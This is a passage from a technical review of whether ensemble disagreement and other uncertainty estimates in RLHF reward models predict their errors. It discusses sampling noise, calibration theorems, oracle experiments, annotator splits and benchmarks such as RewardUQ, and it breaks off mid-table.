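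The members of ensembles that use less compute share even more. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) considers adapters on a single network as a compromise between separate models and separate linear heads. Training only the adapters worked poorly because the network had never learned to predict rewards. The paper therefore fine-tunes the network on some of the preference data before training the ensemble, so every member starts with whatever errors that first stage introduced. The ten linear heads in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble share the entire network, so if its representation does not encode whether a claim in a response is true, none of the heads can reward truth.

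Members also usually learn from the same annotators. If the annotators favor long answers, every member will too. This bias doesn't count as an error on held-out labels from the same annotators, but it does if the goal is to predict what users want.

### Small ensembles

Even v is hard to measure with few members. If the predictions of K members are normally distributed, the standard deviation of their sample variance is √(2/(K − 1)) times the true variance. With three members, that factor is 1, so the typical error in the estimate is as large as the true variance.

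This noise weakens any correlation with error. For Gaussian errors the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so the noise is unrelated to the ensemble's actual error and simply dilutes the signal. The correlation that a researcher would measure is the correlation for the true v multiplied by

1 / √(1 + (2/(K − 1)) × (1 + 1/C²))

where C is the standard deviation of v across pairs divided by its mean. In the example above C is 0.6, and when the shared error equals v the true correlation is 0.34 for any number of members. The measured correlation would be:

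| Members | Relative standard deviation of the sample variance | Share of the correlation that remains | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 42 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Testing on more pairs makes the measured correlation more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.34, because the noise is in the disagreement on each pair. A researcher can estimate how much this noise lowers the correlation by splitting the ensemble into halves and computing the variance within each. The correlation between the two variances across pairs is the square of the share of the original correlation that remains with an ensemble of half the size. With ten members in this example, the two variances would have a correlation of 0.35. These numbers are only a guide for probabilities, which lie between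 0 and 1 and are not Gaussian.

Most ensembles are in the top half of the table. Limited computing power often keeps them to ten members or fewer (Osband, Wen and colleagues, *Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2021). One alternative is to give a single network an extra input, called an epistemic index, and treat the variation in its output across index values as epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this with a reward model of about nine billion parameters. Its index runs from 0 to 100, where 0 gives the ordinary prediction and the other values give 100 more predictions for few extra parameters. Using that many predictions nearly removes the sampling noise, but they share most of a network and probably most of its errors.

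### When disagreement equals test error

In some settings, the rate at which two models disagree closely matches their average error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and counted how often two of them gave different answers on test images, which requires no labels. Networks with different training data and different starting weights disagreed on 34.8% of images, and their average error rate was 33.6%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 30.7% and 33.7%.

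They prove that the two rates are equal in expectation if the votes of the ensemble are calibrated. Applied to preference pairs, the proof is short. Let q be the share of training runs that rank response A higher. Calibration means that among all the pairs with a given q, the recorded label is A on a fraction q of them. Two randomly chosen runs rank such a pair differently with probability 2q(1 − q). A single run is wrong with probability 1 − q when the label is A and with probability q when it is B, so its error rate over these pairs is

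q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The rates match at every value of q, and so they also match overall.

The theorem equates disagreement with error on average, not on each pair. At q = 0.8, two runs disagree 32% of the time. A run is wrong 20% of the time if the label is A and 80% if it is B, which averages to 32% over many such pairs. Jiang and colleagues point out that in practice many images have more disagreement than error and many have less, and the differences cancel. The theorem also applies to the error of individual runs, not to that of the majority ranking, which is wrong on only 20% of the pairs with q = 0.8.

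For preference data, the bigger problem is label noise. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and every reward model has learned this. The models all rank A higher, so they never disagree, but each is wrong on 40% of the labels. For their votes to be calibrated, 40% of the models would have to rank B higher. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments fitted their training labels almost perfectly, so random differences between labels could make the networks differ. Reward models that fit their labels less closely would tend to learn the same majority preference, so their disagreement rate would underestimate their error rate.

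Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels the error rate can be measured directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration can be assumed, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Three measures of calibration error grew as disagreement increased. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds images from another source.

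This undermines disagreement as an estimate of the error rate more than as a way to rank inputs. In the same experiments, test error rose almost linearly with the predicted error, even on CINIC-10, and an uncertainty filter only needs to rank inputs correctly. Jiang and colleagues also found that disagreement approximately equalled test error under several shifts between photos, art, cartoons and sketches. The match was often closer for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, although the researchers had expected shared pretraining to make networks disagree too rarely. So shared pretraining doesn't always suppress disagreement, at least in image classifiers.

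Kirsch and Gal also point out that this disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. The theorem also holds for a single calibrated model if the two "runs" are two labels drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. Evidence for the theorem is therefore not evidence that epistemic uncertainty in particular predicts error. For it to do so, calibration has to hold separately at each level of disagreement or fail in an informative way. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls the first possibility epistemic calibration and finds that some models naturally come close to it. For those models, disagreement would fail the test of added value.

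### What disagreement adds to a single model

Abe and colleagues tested a common explanation of why ensembles are more uncertain on unfamiliar data, which is that their members disagree more there. They trained ensembles of five image classifiers and compared ordinary test images with shifted ones. The members disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement differed between the two sets by a few percentage points at most, or by no statistically significant amount. The members' average uncertainty could therefore account for almost all of the increase in disagreement.

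Their analysis also uses an exact identity for squared error. If p is one member's probability for response A, p̄ is the ensemble's average, and y is 1 when the label is A and 0 when it is B, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − variance of p

Suppose the label is A and two ensemble members give A probabilities of 0.4 and 1. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0, which average 0.18, while their averaged prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the two predictions. Whatever the label, averaging reduces the squared error by exactly this variance, which measures the members' disagreement. If two preference pairs have the same average member error, the ensemble therefore does better on the one with more disagreement. Disagreement can predict higher ensemble error only because the average member error tends to rise faster than the disagreement does.

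A single larger model brings much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wide network of similar accuracy. The gains from the two approaches on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test data and 0.76 on shifted data. They concluded that disagreement shows where a bigger model would help.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this for random feature models, which behave like neural networks with only the last layer trained. When such models have more features than training examples and little regularization, the average of infinitely many of them equals a single model of infinite width. The variance between ensemble members is then the expected squared distance from a member to that infinite-width model. The infinite-width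 model's error is the shared error described above, so disagreement measures how far the members are from a model that may itself be wrong.

If the features are Gaussian, the variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of how well the training data cover the input. This proportionality does not hold for more realistic features, and the two measures differed substantially in Dern and colleagues' simulations.

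Large reward models might agree closely simply because they are large. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each ensemble member is itself an average of many models, disagreement between members falls towards zero as the number of models in each average grows. It argues that large networks behave implicitly like such averages. If so, a disagreement threshold chosen for small reward models would not carry over to large ones.

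*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favorable to ensembles. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the sample of training data and a part due to randomness in training. Ensembles that vary only the random seed capture only the second part, but that part appeared to be the larger one in the paper's experiments. This is reassuring about the estimate of v, but neither part includes the shared error, which recurs for every sample and every seed.

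It is unclear how far the image results apply to reward models. Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement distinguishes shifted images, not whether it predicts errors. Their images also had mostly clear labels, whereas in preference data a single model's uncertainty may largely reflect how split the annotators were. Disagreement between models could therefore add more information to that uncertainty than it could with images.

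### Joint predictions

Osband and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be tested on joint predictions of several labels. Suppose two annotators will label the same pair independently. If every member of an ensemble gives response A a probability of 0.5, the ensemble gives each of the four possible outcomes a probability of 0.25. If half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the probability that both annotators choose A is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. The probability that both choose B is also 0.41, and each of the two mixed outcomes has a probability of 0.09. If the first annotator chooses A, the probability that the second does too rises from 0.5 to 0.82 in the divided ensemble but stays at 0.5 in the one whose members agree.

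The joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole set of labels. Unlike the ordinary log loss, it distinguishes these ensembles:

| | All members predict 0.5 | Half predict 0.1, half predict 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss on one label, in either case below | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Joint loss on two labels if annotators are evenly split | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Joint loss on two labels if the true probability is 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 1.39 | 1.16 |

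Disagreement between models lowers the joint loss when their average prediction is far from the truth and raises it when the labels are just noisy. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with a low ordinary log loss can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low enough joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to reward models. It compared a single small network with an ensemble of ten, all taking input from the same frozen language model. After training on 40,000 labeled pairs, the two had similar ordinary log loss, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. It had this advantage despite heavy label noise, with two labels for the same pair matching only about 62% of the time on average.

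The ensemble's disagreement evidently contained some information about what the ensemble had not yet learned. But a single network treats all labels as independent, so it is a weak baseline, and the researchers describe the comparison as a sanity check. The labels also came from a larger reward model instead of people, so any error that model shared with the ensemble would have counted as correct.

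The test is harder to run on real preference data. Labels for two randomly chosen pairs are almost independent, so their joint loss is close to the sum of their separate losses and reveals little about disagreement. Osband and colleagues avoid this with dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs and draws the full set from them. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, agree that joint predictions matter but propose more realistic tests, in which a model has to use new labels without retraining. They conclude that current methods need better joint predictions.

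*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict two labels for the same input. If seeing the first label changes its prediction for the second, the model had not learned the true probability. The paper proves that when these paired predictions are calibrated, the predicted covariance between the labels equals the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. In the second ensemble above, this covariance would be 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. The distance includes errors that every member of an ensemble would share, because the second label comes from a person rather than another model. The method requires two independent labels for each training pair, but ordinary preference datasets have only one.

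## Tests against a known or estimated true preference

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, which is too little to show how far a reward model's probability is from the true one. Researchers can instead use a model as the annotator and treat its output probability as the true one. Or they can ask several people to judge the same pair and estimate the true probability from the share of them who chose each response.

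### A reward model in place of the annotator

Gleave and Irving used an artificial annotator because an earlier experiment had failed. In that experiment, they wanted to train reward models on fewer human labels, using a dataset of comparisons between machine-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. The dataset has 92,858 training pairs and 50,719 test pairs about Reddit posts, plus 2,284 pairs about news articles that serve as unfamiliar test data. The reward models started from small Gopher language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

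In the failed experiment, the 417-million-parameter model could request 4,096 labels from the training set. For each request, the software drew 16 pairs at random and a selection rule chose one. One rule took the pair with the lowest confidence, and another took the pair with the highest variance in the ensemble members' probabilities. Thompson sampling picked a random member and chose the pair using that member's highest reward. Across five runs, none of these rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random.

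Poor uncertainty estimates could explain this, but so could a selection rule that wasted good ones. Or the pairs might have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than chance. To find out whether the estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving measured the model's error directly:

1. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels.
2. They took a subset of the pairs and replaced each human label with a random draw from the oracle's probability. If the oracle gave summary A a probability of 0.7, A had a 70% chance of becoming the preferred summary.
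3. They trained ensembles of 3 to 42 reward models on the new labels.
4. On held-out pairs, they compared the variance of the members' probabilities with the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

The Spearman correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36, the highest value found, with 42. Larger language models did modestly better. Training each member on its own random half of the data raised the average correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

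Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounts for at most 13% of the variance in the ranks of the errors. If the ranks behave as they would for two normally distributed variables, then of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. With three members, the figure is 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

When Gleave and Irving trained reward models on the human labels and grouped the predictions by confidence, the accuracy in each group was close to the predicted confidence, and it got closer with more parameters and more data. The models' total uncertainty was therefore fairly well calibrated, but their estimates of which part of it more labels would remove were poor.

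Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all shared the same pretrained model. They describe a trade-off in which staying close to that model reduces both the number of labels needed and the differences between members. Their experiments don't test this explanation, since none of their ensembles combined separately pretrained models.

They also extrapolate that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. This looks optimistic. Adding members makes the variance less noisy. If that accounts for the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.36, even an infinite ensemble would reach only about 0.37, according to the formula for sampling noise in the previous section. This number is rough because the formula assumes Gaussian predictions and Pearson correlations.

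Gleave and Irving list other limits. They studied only one task, judging summaries, which is narrow compared with open-ended dialogue, so random selection may have been unusually hard to beat. They tried only ensembles. They also selected only from existing pairs, though training on newly written summaries might have improved the model more.

They conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain the failure to save labels. The oracle test supports this but does not rule out other explanations. There may also have been little to gain from better selection, since even with all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with only 61.8% of human labels on the Reddit test set (95% confidence interval ±3 points across five runs). If the runs with 4,096 labels varied as much, a small benefit would have been undetectable.

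### A repeat from 2026

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) also uses a synthetic oracle to test an ensemble. Each member is a preference model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that one is better. The variance of these probabilities measures how much the members disagree. Formenti and colleagues report that their small-scale experiments support disagreement as an informative proxy for prediction error.

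A proxy for uncertainty can be informative about errors but still predict them weakly. Suppose an ensemble ranked 92% of pairs correctly in the tenth with the lowest variance and 60% in the tenth with the highest, and the error rate rose linearly between them. The overall error rate would be 24%, the error-detection AUROC 0.66, and the correlation between variance rank and ranking errors only 0.24. A filter that discarded the most uncertain tenth would remove more correct rankings than wrong ones.

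Some high-variance errors will also be near-ties, where the oracle's preference is weak. Formenti and colleagues consider these errors less important, so they focus on pairs where the ensemble's average reverses the oracle's preference and the oracle's probability is more than a chosen distance from 0.5.

They then trained two language models against the ensemble. One wrote responses to keep disagreement low, and the other saw each response and wrote an alternative to make disagreement high. The trained models produced more pairs that exceeded a disagreement threshold and reversed the oracle's preference than the untrained versions did. But the training was designed to raise disagreement, so more pairs would cross the threshold even if disagreement didn't predict error. The share of reversals among pairs above the threshold would be a better test of whether it does. Formenti and colleagues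 call the link between disagreement and error heuristic, since models can agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their average is right.

### What an oracle hides

A reward model can learn the preferences of an oracle that is itself a reward model, but human preferences may be harder to learn. An annotator might reject a summary because it misstates the post, while a small language model might not detect the misstatement. If neither the oracle nor the ensemble detects it, they agree, and the test records no error. Ensemble disagreement is least likely to reveal mistakes that the ensemble shares with the oracle, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

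For example, suppose the ensemble's margins differ from the oracle's by Gaussian errors with a variance of 1 on half the pairs and 4 on the rest, and the ensemble's disagreement equals this variance on every pair. The correlation between disagreement and the squared error against the oracle is then 0.34. Now suppose the oracle's margins also differ from the true human margins by an independent Gaussian error with a variance of 2.5 on every pair, which matches the average variance of the ensemble's errors. The correlation between disagreement and the ensemble's squared error against the human margins is only 0.20. If the variance of the oracle's errors were instead four times as large on the second half of the pairs as on the first, like the ensemble's, the correlation would stay at 0.34.

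The oracle's labels also lack some patterns found in human labels. Each label is an independent draw from one probability, but a real annotator may consistently favor short answers or lose concentration after many pairs. An oracle that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A weak correlation between uncertainty and error measured against an oracle is therefore more informative than a strong one. Gleave and Irving's ensembles did poorly even though label noise did not affect the measured error and a reward model had already represented the target function. Good results in the same setting might not hold for preferences from human annotators.

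One improvement would be an oracle with a different origin from the ensemble. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained twenty reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B and took their true rewards from a separate public reward model not used in the training, so errors shared by all twenty could be detected. But they used this design to compare language models trained on the rewards, and did not report whether the ensemble's variance matched its error on individual pairs.

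### How precise is a split between annotators?

Asking several people to judge the same pair removes the need for an oracle. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Its annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two ratings gives the preference.

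Annotators often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues call a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divided. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 and 0.389 in a version that gives more weight to larger differences. The usual HelpSteer2 release leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model tested on it is scored against less noisy labels than the annotators produced.

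With so few annotators, the split on one pair is a very rough estimate of the true probability. If n people judge a pair and each independently prefers A with probability p, the share who choose A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows what this means for the usual numbers of annotators:

| Annotators | Standard error when p = 0.7 | Evenly split pair looks unanimous | Pair with p = 0.9 looks divided | Correlation of true and observed disagreement |
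|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 25% | 27% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 13% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6% | 41% | 0.60 |

The last column assumes that p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. True disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people would choose differently, 2p(1 − p), and observed disagreement is the share of annotator pairs who did. A reward model that predicted the true disagreement on every response pair would have a correlation of only 0.53 with the observed disagreement of four annotators. A correlation of 0.9 would require 28 annotators per response pair.

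Annotator splits are much better for comparing groups of pairs. The average observed disagreement across a thousand pairs is close to the true average, so researchers can reliably test whether annotators disagree more, on average, where a reward model is less confident.

### Do reward models recognize divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on several reward models they trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because the training data for both included parts of HelpSteer2. The task was to identify pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, which make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller margin as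 a prediction that annotators were divided.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC for divided pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 65.1% | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron | 63.8% | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
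| Predicted mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The margins of ordinary reward models did not help identify which pairs divided people. If the test sets have the same share of divided pairs as the full datasets, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the values below 0.5 are consistent with chance. Nemotron's margins were larger on divided pairs, which is the wrong direction, and its AUROC of 0.400 is probably not due to chance.

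Imprecise splits can't explain these results, because they pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. They do limit the highest AUROC a model can reach. With four annotators and uniform true probabilities, even a model that predicted every true probability exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 for distinguishing split pairs from unanimous ones. Zhang and colleagues define divided pairs differently, so their maximum may not be 0.80, but 0.615 is probably closer to it than it looks.

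Reward models were less confident when annotators had no preference. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.75 and 0.67. But when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the model's margins were similar to those on agreed pairs. Its small margins on ties may also have lowered the AUROC if the comparison group included ties, although small margins are appropriate for those pairs.

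Majority voting must hide some of the disagreement, but training on every annotator's label did not help, so there must be another cause. The responses that divide people may differ in conspicuous ways that also produce large margins. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of divided pairs, they attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 at least partly to length. A reward model that has learned to favor detail would be confident on such pairs, even if many readers want a short answer.

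This matters for predicting ranking errors because much of the predictable error in preference data comes from pairs that divide annotators. Suppose, as in an earlier example of the ceiling set by noisy labels, that annotators split evenly on half the pairs and agree on the rest. A model that ranks every agreed pair correctly, and is less confident on every split pair than on any agreed pair, has an error-detection AUROC of 0.83. If its confidence were instead distributed the same way on both halves, its AUROC would be 0.5.

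The two models that predict a spread did better, with little or no loss of accuracy. One predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. It learns from every annotator's label, including whether the preference was slight or significant, and flags a pair when the gap between the means is small compared with the standard deviations. The other predicts how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5 and flags responses likely to receive both extremes.

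Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. In the same study, one judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

### Human disagreement or the model's own mistakes?

A predicted spread that matches human disagreement is a good estimate of label noise, but it may be unrelated to the reward model's own errors.

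Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use reward models that output a distribution of rewards for each response. The spread of this distribution represents hidden context, which is anything that affects the label but isn't in the model's input, such as who the annotator was. They stress that the spread is not meant to capture uncertainty from limited data and would remain even with infinite data.

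They tested it on a dataset in which they knew one source of hidden context. Annotators had labeled half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was more harmless, but the reward model did not know which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in rewards the model attributed to differences between responses:

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

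A model that predicts means and variances had an r² of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 when trained only on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 when trained on both. For a model that predicts probabilities for a set of fixed reward values, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² with both sets shows that mixing labels given under contradictory instructions increased the predicted spread, as it should.

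This evidence is about whole datasets and doesn't show that the spread is larger on the pairs that divide people. When Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-variance version on individual pairs, it had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, but it ranked only 53.3% and 57.4% of pairs correctly. Their own version, which also learns from ties and the strength of each preference, did better on both measures. Another weakness of the evidence is that adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards changes the r² values without changing any preference within a prompt. The arbitrary overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect r².

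Fang and colleagues checked predicted variances in a simulation where they knew the true mean and variance of every reward. Their model, trained on both preferences and coarse quality labels for single responses, recovered both quantities, while models trained only on preferences did not. Here too, the variance represents label noise.

Testing whether a reward model's uncertainty tracks its errors requires comparing its probability with the annotators' split, but the squared difference between the two is misleading because it includes label noise. Let q be the model's probability for response A, p the true probability that an annotator chooses A, and s the share of n annotators who chose it. The expected value of (q − s)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n. The last term is the label noise, which is largest on pairs that divide people. A model that gives the exact true probability on every pair has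 no error. With four annotators, its expected squared difference is still 0.063 where p is 0.5 and 0.012 where p is 0.95, so its uncertainty would seem to predict errors.

The split itself supplies a correction:

corrected squared error = (q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

If the annotators are independent, this has an expected value of (q − p)². It is useless for a single pair, where it can even be negative. For example, a model that predicts 0.5 when the annotators split 2–2 gets −0.083. Averages over many pairs are meaningful, so a researcher could sort held-out pairs by ensemble disagreement and compare the average corrected error in the top and bottom fifths. MultiPref and the individual annotations from HelpSteer2 already include enough annotators for this.

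Results on images give a reason to check whether model uncertainty follows human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared several measures of model uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators on two image datasets and found that they largely did not match. It did not test deep ensembles, and it recommends evaluation sets with several annotations per image.

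Annotators can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with their preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, perhaps because some annotators overlooked the errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators give the same answer when asked later, with different wording and with the responses in a different order. It would then attribute the variance from inconsistent answers to the labeling process, and only the rest to real differences in preference.

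Repeat labels from the same person can help show whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because each person's answers vary. Suppose each annotator has a personal probability of choosing A. In these terms, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the chance that two different annotators disagree, minus the chance that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions, is twice the variance of the personal probabilities. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, both chances are 48%. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, two annotators still disagree 48% of the time, but nobody changes their answer. This works only if people judge the pair afresh instead of remembering their earlier answer.

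A reward model that doesn't take the annotator's identity as an input has to treat both cases as label noise, and more preference pairs would not reduce the noise in either. But if people consistently want different things, adding the annotator's identity as an input could remove the noise completely.

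## Tests on held-out pairs with one label each

Several studies have tested uncertainty on held-out data with only one label per item, and most report favorable results. In nearly all of them, something other than the uncertainty could have produced the result, such as a large margin, a more accurate reward model or an easier set of test items.

### Intervals that do not overlap

The broadest comparison is *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, which tests four methods:

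- an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters
- dropout with 20 runs, on a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose reward for a response depends on how much that training raised the response's probability
- a Bayesian last layer.

The starting models are plain Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tried them only up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested every model on RewardBench.

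A pair counts as confident if the intervals around its two rewards do not overlap. Each interval extends β times the response's uncertainty above and below the reward, where β is a fixed multiplier.

The ranking score rises with the number of confident pairs the model ranks correctly ("true") and falls with the number it ranks wrongly ("false").

The Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but the 20 small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads both leave the language model frozen, and they did much better on Skywork models than on plain Qwen3. On plain Qwen3 they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network itself. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in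 the larger ones.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether the uncertainty was informative. The intervals fail to overlap when

|r_A − r_B| > β(u_A + u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the uncertainties of the two responses. If every response had the same uncertainty, the right-hand side would be constant and "confident" would just mean that the margin was large. The table shows what happens if the ideal reward model from the earlier example, whose confidence is always correct and is uniform between 0.5 and 1, gives every response an interval of the same width:

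| Interval extends either way by | Confident, true | Confident, false | Unconfident, true | Unconfident, false | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 0.42 |
| 1.39 | 11.4% | 0.3% | 63.6% | 24.7% | 0.13 |

In the second row, the intervals raise the score from 0.31 to 0.42, although their widths contain no information about any pair. In the third row, the intervals are four times as wide and the score falls to 0.13.

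The size of the multiplier therefore matters a lot. *RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for the small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A constant uncertainty of 0.69 would give the second row with a multiplier of 0.5 and the third row with a multiplier of 2. Different multipliers may be reasonable because the methods measure uncertainty on different scales, but a method could then rank first because its multiplier suited the ranking score.

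The Bayesian layer's intervals may be especially narrow. In the full formula for H, each training pair has a weight of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 (p is the predicted probability). *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the weights to save computation, which in effect sets them all to 1. Wherever the training data dominate the prior, this at least halves the uncertainty, and the multiplier of 0.5 halves it again. H includes only the pairs used to train the last layer, not the 26 million that shaped the Skywork models. If the intervals are narrow enough, nearly every prediction counts as confident, and the score is close to the one in the first row, which depends only on accuracy.

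A fairer test would not depend on the choice of multiplier β. A pair is confident when |r_A − r_B| / (u_A + u_B) exceeds β, so ranking pairs by this ratio covers every possible β. If the ratio detected errors with a higher AUROC than the margin |r_A − r_B| alone, the widths u_A and u_B would be adding information. The two AUROCs would be identical if all widths were equal.

*RewardUQ* also checks the calibration of the intervals. The largest and smallest margins possible within the two intervals give upper and lower bounds on the probability that A is preferred. If A has a reward of 1.0, B has a reward of 0.2 and both intervals extend 0.3 either way, the margin lies between 0.2 and 1.4 and the probability between 0.55 and 0.80. The researchers sort pairs into bins by their upper bound and compare the average bound in each bin with how often annotators preferred A. The bound calibration error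 is the average amount by which these frequencies exceed the bounds, counting bins where they don't as zero.

For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the bound calibration error was below 0.01 and the ordinary calibration error was below 0.1. A low bound calibration error is easy to achieve. Very wide intervals put the bounds at 0 and 1, so no frequency can fall outside them. Even intervals of zero width have a bound calibration error only half the ordinary one, because overestimates and underestimates are equally common once each pair appears in both orders. A low bound calibration error therefore shows that the intervals are wide enough on average, but not that they are wider on the pairs the model gets wrong.

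The finding about starting models has a similar problem. Models that started from Skywork ranked more pairs correctly and also had more confident true pairs, but a more accurate model would have more such pairs even if its intervals all had the same width. The advice to start from a good reward model is sound, but it doesn't depend on the uncertainty being informative.

### Error on the least uncertain half

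*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from June 2026, uses a more direct test. It sorts the test items by each method's uncertainty and measures the error on the less uncertain half.

Each item is a single response with a rating, not a pair. The ratings are for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's own method, UARM, predicts a series of quantiles for each rating, values that the rating should fall below with given probabilities. It uses the median as the reward. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training data to find how many consecutive gaps between quantiles the intervals must span to contain 90% of the ratings. For a new response, UARM takes the narrowest interval that spans that many gaps and uses its width as the uncertainty.

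The main measure is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the ratings. Because all three are calculated on the half that a method keeps, dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² recovers the variance of the ratings in that half. The last column of the table shows this for UltraFeedback:

| How the half was chosen | R², HelpSteer | R², PKU-SafeRLHF | R², UltraFeedback | Mean squared error, UltraFeedback | Variance of ratings, UltraFeedback |
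|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.357 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.39 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.863 | 0.607 | 0.949 | 2.41 |
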